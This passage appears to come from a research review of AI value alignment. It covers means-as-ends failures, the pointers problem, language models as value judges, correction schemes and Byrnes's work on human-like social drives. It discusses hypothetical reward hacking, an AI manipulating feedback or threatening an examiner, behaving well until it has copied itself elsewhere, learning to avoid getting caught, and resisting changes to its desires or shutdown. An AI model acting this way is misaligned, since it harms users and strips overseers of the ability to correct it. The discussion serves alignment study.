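Suppose the true value of outcomes must average at least 0.5, and optimising an arbitrary objective would achieve only about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is smaller than a typical photograph file. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive sizes by assuming that each outcome is a long history, that singling out a safe one might take terabytes, and that the AI might need millions or billions of alternatives.

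They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version of the theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but the groups are still independent. A correct formal model of human values would violate this assumption, because a single formula from signals to values would determine the value of countless outcomes. If that formula took a million bits to write, no objective would need more than that. The theorem therefore shows how hard the task is without such a formula, and is not a reason to stop looking for one.

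### Means that look like ends

A reading of someone's overall valence could reflect things they value that nobody thought to list. For example, loneliness would lower it even if friendship had been left out. But learned valence attaches to means as well as ends, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that an AI can fail badly if it confuses the two.

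Their example has an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1 and an end with a large reward. The means becomes available only occasionally. The AI can stay at the means indefinitely, but the end always leads back to the ordinary state.

Suppose a woman loves reunions with old friends, who live far away. On any ordinary day, there is a 1 in 98 chance that they are all free. She then spends a tiring day travelling, attends the reunion and returns to ordinary life, so the cycle takes 100 days on average. In the table, a day's value is how much more reward she can expect from that day onwards than from an ordinary day onwards.

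| | Ordinary day | Travelling | Reunion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −1 | 101 |
| Value | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 97% reward, 3% value | 0 | 1.97 | 100.97 |

Her true rewards average 1 per day for the cycle and −1 for endless travelling. But an AI whose objective was the mixture in the last row would score the cycle at about 1.03 per day and endless travelling at 1.97, so it would keep her travelling forever, which is the worst policy available. With these numbers, any mixture containing more than about 2% value has this effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed proportion of value, however small, is enough if the end is sufficiently rewarding and rare.

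The danger arises in environments where an AI can't reach the rewarding states often but can linger at a promising state that is unrewarding in itself. The proof covers only the three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures elsewhere. They cite a program that was trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. To finish the level, it had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist their compulsions for a minute and never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would bring it no more reward.

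Such mixtures can arise when an AI learns from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or be thinking of their health. A common training method assumes that people choose according to immediate rewards alone, but they also consider what will follow. If people compare single steps and the AI sees enough comparisons, the method recovers the value function instead of the reward function.

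Sotala's proposal to look for human values in representations of the value function faces the same problem. In the bakery example, the counter ended up with a value of 10 and the table with a value of 0. An AI that took these numbers as a measure of what the learner ultimately wants would keep the learner at the counter and never let them eat.

Engineers can use value safely by rewarding an agent for increases in value and penalising it equally for decreases, so that it gains nothing by lingering on the way to its goal. But they have to know which part of the signal is value. The reward function determines what counts as an end for an artificial agent, whereas in people means can become ends, as conquest did for Rigoli's Alexander. An AI that treated conquest as only a means to admiration would also misunderstand him.

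### Finding a friend's happiness in the world

Even if an AI knew exactly what a person valued, it would still have to identify those things in its own model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people mostly value things they infer and cannot observe directly, such as how other people feel. A woman who cares about her friend Tom wants him to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that he is. But "friend" and "happy" are concepts in her model of the world. An AI that predicted events from the movements of particles might have no such concepts, so it would need to work out which physical states correspond to Tom being happy.

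| Possible meaning of "Tom is happy" | He enjoys his birthday | He takes a drug that brings empty bliss | He hides his grief at a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| He smiles and laughs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His brain shows strong pleasure signals | Yes | Yes | No |
| He feels good about how his life is really going | Yes | No | No |

All three definitions fit the birthday and most of what she has seen of Tom. They differ in the other two cases, and an AI could make such cases common. The word "friend" raises similar questions. If an AI built an exact copy of Tom, a complete physical description of both bodies would not determine which one she cares about.

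Asking people to judge possible worlds does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of different worlds, some with a genocide in a distant country. The person gives low rankings only to worlds where they notice mass graves in the news, so the AI infers that they prefer genocides to be hidden. If people ranked the AI's actions instead, they could not foresee all the consequences, and some actions would not fit their concepts. Genetic engineering, for example, might have made no sense to a premodern thinker. People's behaviour is no better a guide, because it reveals nothing about how much they care about those whom their choices will never affect.

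The AI therefore faces a dilemma. If it uses the woman's picture of the world, it adopts her factual mistakes, but if it uses its own, her values may not refer to anything in it. An extreme example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy when nothing in the world corresponds to a ghost. Tom's happiness is a more hopeful case. Wentworth points out that some concepts describe patterns that anyone could discover. Even an alien, for example, could learn from one tree what to expect of others. Happiness may be such a pattern if feelings, behaviour and brain states usually occur together, but this would not settle what to do when they don't.

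Worley's model avoids the problem only because it scores the world as a person perceives it, so appearances alone can satisfy the woman. If it scored the true state of the world instead, the problem would return, because someone would have to specify which physical states count as Tom's happiness.

### Can a language model supply the definition?

Language models have learned to use words like "happy" without anyone defining them. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. He thought they had expected it to be hard to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. But GPT-4 already gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. He concluded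 that designers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome is good, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

In Barnett's summary, the MIRI researchers reply that they always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and thought the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers do not show that it cares, but he quotes earlier statements suggesting that the researchers also expected specification to be hard. For example, in a 2017 talk Soares compared a misspecified AI to the enchanted broom that floods Mickey Mouse's workshop because Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to use language so well so early. The quotations support Barnett's reading of the history, though he says the researchers' current arguments matter far more.

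His evidence was everyday experience with GPT-4 rather than a systematic test. Still, researchers have partly done what he proposed. Smart and colleagues reviewed value alignment papers and found that many used language models in place of human judges. They warn that this could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values that AI systems learn.

Powell's objection to Hibbard showed that knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. To make an AI act on a language model's judgements, its designers would have to train it to pursue outcomes that the model rates highly, and the model's mistakes would then matter much more. Suppose the model wrongly gives its highest rating to one plan in 10,000, at random. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a mistake, while one that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one and may choose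 it. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand moral judgement better than a human's. That seems fair for an assistant that considers a handful of options, but not for a system that searches for the highest-rated plan. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's post, adds that even a perfect model of how people evaluate options would lead an AI to optimise for options that look good to people but may not be good.

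Unprecedented cases are also difficult. People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. A language model trained only on texts from 1890 might have judged that flying over a farm is trespassing. A present-day model's training data contains much more about friendship than about what people owe to an exact copy of a friend. The model could answer a question about the copy fluently, but there is no settled human view to check its answer against.

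For ordinary cases, a learned judge is probably already better than any formula people could write. A formal model could still be useful in new cases if it explained how people's judgements arise.

### Pushing less and correcting more

Keeping the AI uncertain about its objective can reduce the harm from errors. Suppose the retired man's AI thinks there is a 10% chance that he values his friends as much as his comfort, and a 90% chance that he doesn't value them at all. To maximise his expected utility, it would spend about £9 a week on friends. His utility would be 6.7, which is lower than at the start but much better than if the AI ignored his friends. An AI that expected to learn more would also have a reason to ask him before cancelling any visits. But uncertainty doesn't help if none of the objectives the AI considers possible include friends.

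Designers could also limit how hard the AI optimises. In their paper on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues penalise the AI for departing from a harmless default. They prove that, under mild conditions, some combination of objective and degree of restraint beats the default, even when designers have only a little information about people's values. In the man's case, the right degree of restraint would stop the AI at £50. The proof doesn't show how to find that degree, and restraint also reduces the benefits that a capable AI could bring.

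Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an AI that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in its objective then benefits the person, provided the objective correctly describes how much they value the attributes it includes. In the man's case, the AI could do nothing, because he already spends his whole budget. The designers would also have to make the AI preserve things they had forgotten to mention.

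Another remedy is to keep correcting the objective. At the start, an extra pound adds about 0.05 to the man's utility if he spends it on comfort and about 0.01 if he spends it on friends, so comfort is a good objective for the time being. If he reviews the AI's work after every £10 it moves, he can stop it at £50. If it moves £70 before the first review, his utility falls to 6.8, below its starting level.

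Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular correction can guarantee improvement until the person would value an extra pound equally whichever of the most important attributes it was spent on. The person must know which attributes matter most at each review, and the AI must waste nothing and change the world slowly enough for the reviews to keep up. If the AI might waste resources, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee also requires that the AI not interfere with the corrections, but Hibbard found that an AI might have a reason to interfere.

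Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual correction would avert a catastrophe. Much depends on whether the person can notice that something is wrong. The retired man would soon miss his friends and could change his instructions. The woman might never learn that Tom's smiles hide his grief, so she would not know to correct the AI's objective.

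## Giving an AI human-like drives

A description of human values can always leave something out. Some researchers would rather give an AI the kind of drives that people's values grow from and let it form its own values. Such an AI might protect Tom's real happiness because it cared about him, as his friend does, even if nobody could check.

### Seven emotional systems

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) look for a starting point in what people share with other mammals. They divide human values informally into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use a list of seven emotional systems, located mostly beneath the cortex, described by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven.

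| System | What it drives | Example of what an AI would still have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploring and searching | What is worth finding |
| Rage | Attacking a particular threat | What people regard as an insult |
| Fear | Freezing, then escaping | Which situations are dangerous |
| Lust | Courtship and reproduction | Customs of courtship |
| Care | Tenderness, especially towards offspring | Who counts as family |
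| Panic/grief | Distress at separation | Whose absence matters |
| Play | Lighthearted contact and practice | The rules of a game |

Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that knows a cat is nutritious but not that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner. A robot that expected people to form attachments would need less evidence to avoid this mistake. Suppose that, on a given evening, the owner is three times as likely to stroke the cat if it is a companion as if it is food. A robot that starts out 50% sure that the cat is a companion will be over 99% sure after seeing the owner stroke it on five evenings, while one that starts out 1% sure will need nine such evenings to reach that level.

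In this example, the seven systems serve as assumptions about people. But Sarma and Hay also describe an AI built around a mammalian goal structure, which would have these motives itself. An AI that gets angry is much more worrying than one that only expects people to. Sarma and Hay also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no purpose of its own and no inborn desire to protect itself. A robot with its own fear system would violate this principle.

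They hope that an AI could resolve many conflicts by tracing them to values that people share. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice and the other wants Italian because he likes noodles, both may be happy with Thai. But shared values can also cause conflict, as when two parents want custody of the same child. The proposal gives no equations for the seven systems or their relative strengths, so an engineer could not yet implement it.

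### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes's *Two Subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, describes how such drives could shape a learner. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes up more than 90% of the human brain. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by the genome and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a person's learns to seek status largely because they receive different rewards, much as one program can learn either chess or Go.

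The Steering Subsystem has no access to learned concepts. The genome can build a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes a mouse run from a possible bird. It cannot connect a circuit to the cortical neurons for "debt" or "colleague", because nobody can know before birth which neurons those will be. Yet the shame a scientist feels when she makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires depends on learned concepts.

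A sympathetic essay in the magazine *Asterisk* explains Byrnes's solution. Circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's reactions from a person's thoughts. Once an assessor has learned which thoughts come before a reaction, those thoughts alone can set it off. For example, a baby laughs when it senses slight danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles it. An adult laughs at an awkward remark because an assessor has learned to recognise more abstract mixtures of threat and safety.

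Some findings are consistent with this theory. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Neither finding shows whether human brains contain Thought Assessors. According to the essay, the theory is "far from validated in its details", and testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

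Byrnes sorts possible drives for an AI into three groups. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence. Others, such as sympathy and disgust, are human but optional. The rest are inventions, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. He argues that social drives are optional because some sociopaths are highly capable despite lacking the usual ones. His evidence comes partly from people he has known, but he only needs to show that intelligence does not guarantee kindness. He expects developers to choose the invented drives by default because they are easy to program and work well until the AI becomes capable of hacking the bank.

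### The social drives

*Social Drives 1*, a 2025 post by Byrnes, distinguishes four kinds of social reward:

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy: I enjoy their happiness | Approval: I enjoy their good opinion |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I enjoy their suffering | Provocation: I enjoy picking a fight |

To have such drives, an AI would need to detect people, distinguish friends from enemies, estimate how others feel and judge how much each person matters to it. The drives would also have to work when nobody else is present, because people worry about friends who are far away. Byrnes hypothesizes that one group of connected circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces all four rewards. The fuller account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is subtitled "a sketch". He thinks love, play and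 loneliness depend on further circuits. Nobody yet knows how any of these drives work in enough detail to program them.

Beren Millidge has argued that empathy develops without a special drive, because a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will respond similarly when something similar happens to someone else. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. A boy might wince when his sister stubs her toe, but because his own toe doesn't hurt, he would soon stop wincing unless he had a drive that made her pain unpleasant to him.

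A 2024 simulation by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man supports Byrnes on this point. Their agents learned by reinforcement to keep their own internal states in balance, as in the homeostatic theory of reward. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state, and in another, the partner's distress directly disturbed the agent's own state. Across three simple environments, the agents learned to help only in the second version. Suppose an agent can gain 1 unit of reward by eating some food, or relieve 9 units of its partner's need by giving the food away. If the partner's need doesn't affect the agent, the agent will eat the food, however accurately it perceives that need. If a fifth of the partner's relief counts as the agent's own reward, giving is worth 1.8 units to the agent, so it will share.

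In *Visceral Machines* (2019), Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor measured people's pulses in a driving simulator and trained a network to predict their pulse response from what the driver could see. A second program then learned to drive with this prediction as an additional reward. It learned faster than a program without the extra reward and had fewer collisions while learning.

Both systems are far from having human values. The driving program acquired something like a driver's nervousness, which helps it avoid crashes but gives it no reason to care about the people in other cars. Yoshida and Man's agents came to help others, but the researchers had built in the connection between one agent's state and the other's. An AI among people would have to infer their needs from the outside and decide whose needs should affect it, which is the part of the human mechanism that remains unknown.

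### Why not reward something simpler?

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a much easier source of motivation in their 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. The reward could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's feedback would adjust how the reward combines these measurements.

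Byrnes's reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), objects that a capable AI could raise each of these measurements in ways the user would hate. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. To raise the user's Spanish score, it could threaten the examiner. Feedback does not solve the problem, because the AI could manipulate the feedback too, as the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. Finding a clever way to choose among many combinations of 100 measurements does not help either if every combination rewards dangerous behaviour.

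Engineers usually deal with such failures by changing the reward and retraining the program. When a program playing a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles, for instance, they could add rewards for following the course. Byrnes expects this to work until an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until it has copied itself elsewhere. A reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to make AI extremely capable. Byrnes agreed that ordinary corrections should keep working on current language models, but he is concerned about later systems that learn almost everything by reinforcement.

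He also thinks that people's experience with language models makes them too optimistic about these later systems. A language model first learns by imitating human text, so it picks up much of people's ordinary decency. An agent that learns from rewards instead doesn't acquire decency this way, and it may be friendly only because friendly behavior has been rewarded so far.

### Does a trained agent want its reward?

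Byrnes's examples seem to assume that an AI will try to get as much reward as it can. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). As in shard theory, which he helped develop, reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, and he argues that the agent need not come to care about reward itself. One of the simplest learning rules he has in mind is

Δθ = α × r × ∇ ln π(a | s).

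Here θ stands for the program's adjustable numbers, Δθ for the change in them, α for the step size and π(a | s) for the probability that the program takes action a in state s. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. The reward r therefore determines how strongly the program reinforces the action it has just taken. The rule does not require the program to represent r or to aim for it.

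Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and would get 10 if it pressed its own reward button. If it has never pressed the button, training has strengthened only its habits of finding and binning rubbish. Turner expects a clever robot to leave the button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would weaken its interest in clean rooms. Proofs that some reinforcement learners find the most rewarding behaviour assume that the learner explores thoroughly, but a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

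In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the argument to programs that adjust their behaviour directly, without planning ahead using a model of the world. Byrnes is mainly concerned with agents that do plan. Turner also accepts that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

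If Turner is even partly right, engineers could copy a human drive perfectly and still not know what values it would produce, because those values would depend on what the AI was thinking and doing when it received rewards.

### Training desires too closely or too loosely

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, August 2025) connects the two views. The kind of agent Byrnes expects has one learning process for facts and another for desires. In people, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda is an example of the first, and coming to want a new hobby after enjoying it is an example of the second. The longer the second process runs, the more closely an agent's desires match its reward, including any mistakes in the reward. An obvious remedy is to stop that process early, while the agent still wants roughly what its designers intended.

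But the agent may learn the wrong desire first. Suppose trainers punish an AI whenever they catch it misleading them. They want it to learn "don't mislead people", but "don't get caught" fits the punishments better. Byrnes expects the AI to learn the second rule first, because it is more directly connected to the trainers' annoyance. Stopping the learning early would then preserve the wrong rule, so designers would have to block some changes to the AI's desires and allow others.

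He thinks that human compassion does something like this. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a small bubble tea for his wife if he lets it destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would know, but he would refuse because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant. He hypothesizes that the brain refines its detector of other people only when its senses indicate that someone is there. The detector would keep working at other times, but would not learn from them. If it did, it might learn that harming absent people has no unpleasant consequences.

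Stopping too soon is also dangerous, because the result may depend on the accidental order in which the agent acquired its desires, and its concepts may fail in new situations. Suppose engineers find the concept "human flourishing" inside an AI, make it the AI's strongest desire and prevent that desire from fading. When people wonder whether a new technology would help humanity flourish, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel. An AI without human social drives could not check the idea against such feelings, and might extend the concept in ways that people would find absurd.

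One reader replied that Claude models already reason well about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from their training. Byrnes's post partly anticipates this point. Science fiction on the internet covers many strange possibilities, so a model's good answer about one of them does not show how it would handle something as foreign to it as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

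### Cruelty, upbringing and obedience

One objection to copying human drives is that they also produce cruelty. Two of Byrnes's four social rewards make people enjoy harming or fighting their enemies. If he is right that the same circuits produce both sympathy and spite, designers who wanted to leave these rewards out would have to understand the circuits well enough to separate the two.

Sympathy can also go wrong without any enemies. Byrnes's verbal account suggests a simple formula:

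reward = s × a × w,

where s is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, a measures how much attention and importance the person receives, and w is how well they seem to be doing. Suppose someone is in pain, with w at −3 and a at 2. Helping costs 2 units of effort and raises w to 0, while looking away reduces a to 0.

| | Friend, sympathy alone | Friend, with 3 units of approval for helping | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
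| Keep watching | −6 | −6 | 6 |
| Help | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Look away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people felt only sympathy, their best option would be to look away from suffering. Byrnes suggests that people often help anyway partly because they like to see themselves as someone others would admire. The desire for approval also restrains sympathy, which would otherwise motivate people to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. An AI with sympathy but little interest in people's approval might drug them in this way.

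Drives are not enough without a suitable upbringing either. The reader who mentioned Claude also pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. He thinks much of morality comes from culture, the advantages of cooperation, and reasoning that extends people's first reactions. Byrnes unintentionally gives another example when he warns that AI might treat humans as Europeans treated Native Americans, since the colonists presumably had ordinary human drives, including sympathy.

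Sarma and Hay expect an AI to learn culture much as children learn customs about food, without living through the history behind them. But whether it adopts what it learns depends on its drives. Byrnes gives the example of seeing Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns only how to get ice cream. Most people also feel some desire to do the same as Ahmed, especially if they admire him. An AI would therefore need both the drives and a good upbringing. Nobody knows what kind of childhood would suit a mind that can copy itself and may soon have little need of other people's goodwill.

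Even a well-brought-up AI might not obey. Byrnes imagines a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament who is offered a meditation course that would make him content with the world as it is. He refuses because he would abandon the campaign if he took it. For the same reason, an AI that cared about people might stop engineers from changing how it cares, whether or not its idea of caring was good. Byrnes sees this tendency to resist change as strong but not inevitable, since people are often glad that their desires have changed with age.

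He hopes that an AI could keep people around because it enjoys their company, even if they contribute nothing economically, as people do with their pets and retired parents. The comparison with pets is only partly reassuring, because even a kind owner decides where the dog lives and whether it may have puppies.

Heylighen gives a reason to avoid such drives: copying them from mammals could introduce the motives that people fear in AI. He argues that organisms have inherent values because they must keep themselves alive, and that competition for resources made them selfish and eager to dominate. Developers and users, by contrast, select language models for usefulness. These models acquire preferences from human text and feedback, but have no drive of their own to survive or rule. He concludes that the real task is to make them apply the ethical values they have already learned.

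This is a good argument against copying rage or the wish for status, but a less convincing reason to expect that an AI without such drives will be safe. An agent with a month of work left to do has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. Heylighen rejects the general claim that goals give agents such reasons, because he thinks a complete utility function is impossible. But to refuse the meditation course, the disarmament campaigner needs only a long-term aim and a rough idea of what would undermine it.

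Heylighen's account is also a better fit for systems that learn mostly by imitating people than for those that learn mostly from results. Byrnes reported in 2025 that sociopathic behaviour in language models was still rare but increasing as reinforcement learning contributed more to their abilities. Training an agent with reinforcement learning already gives it drives, whether or not they resemble human ones.
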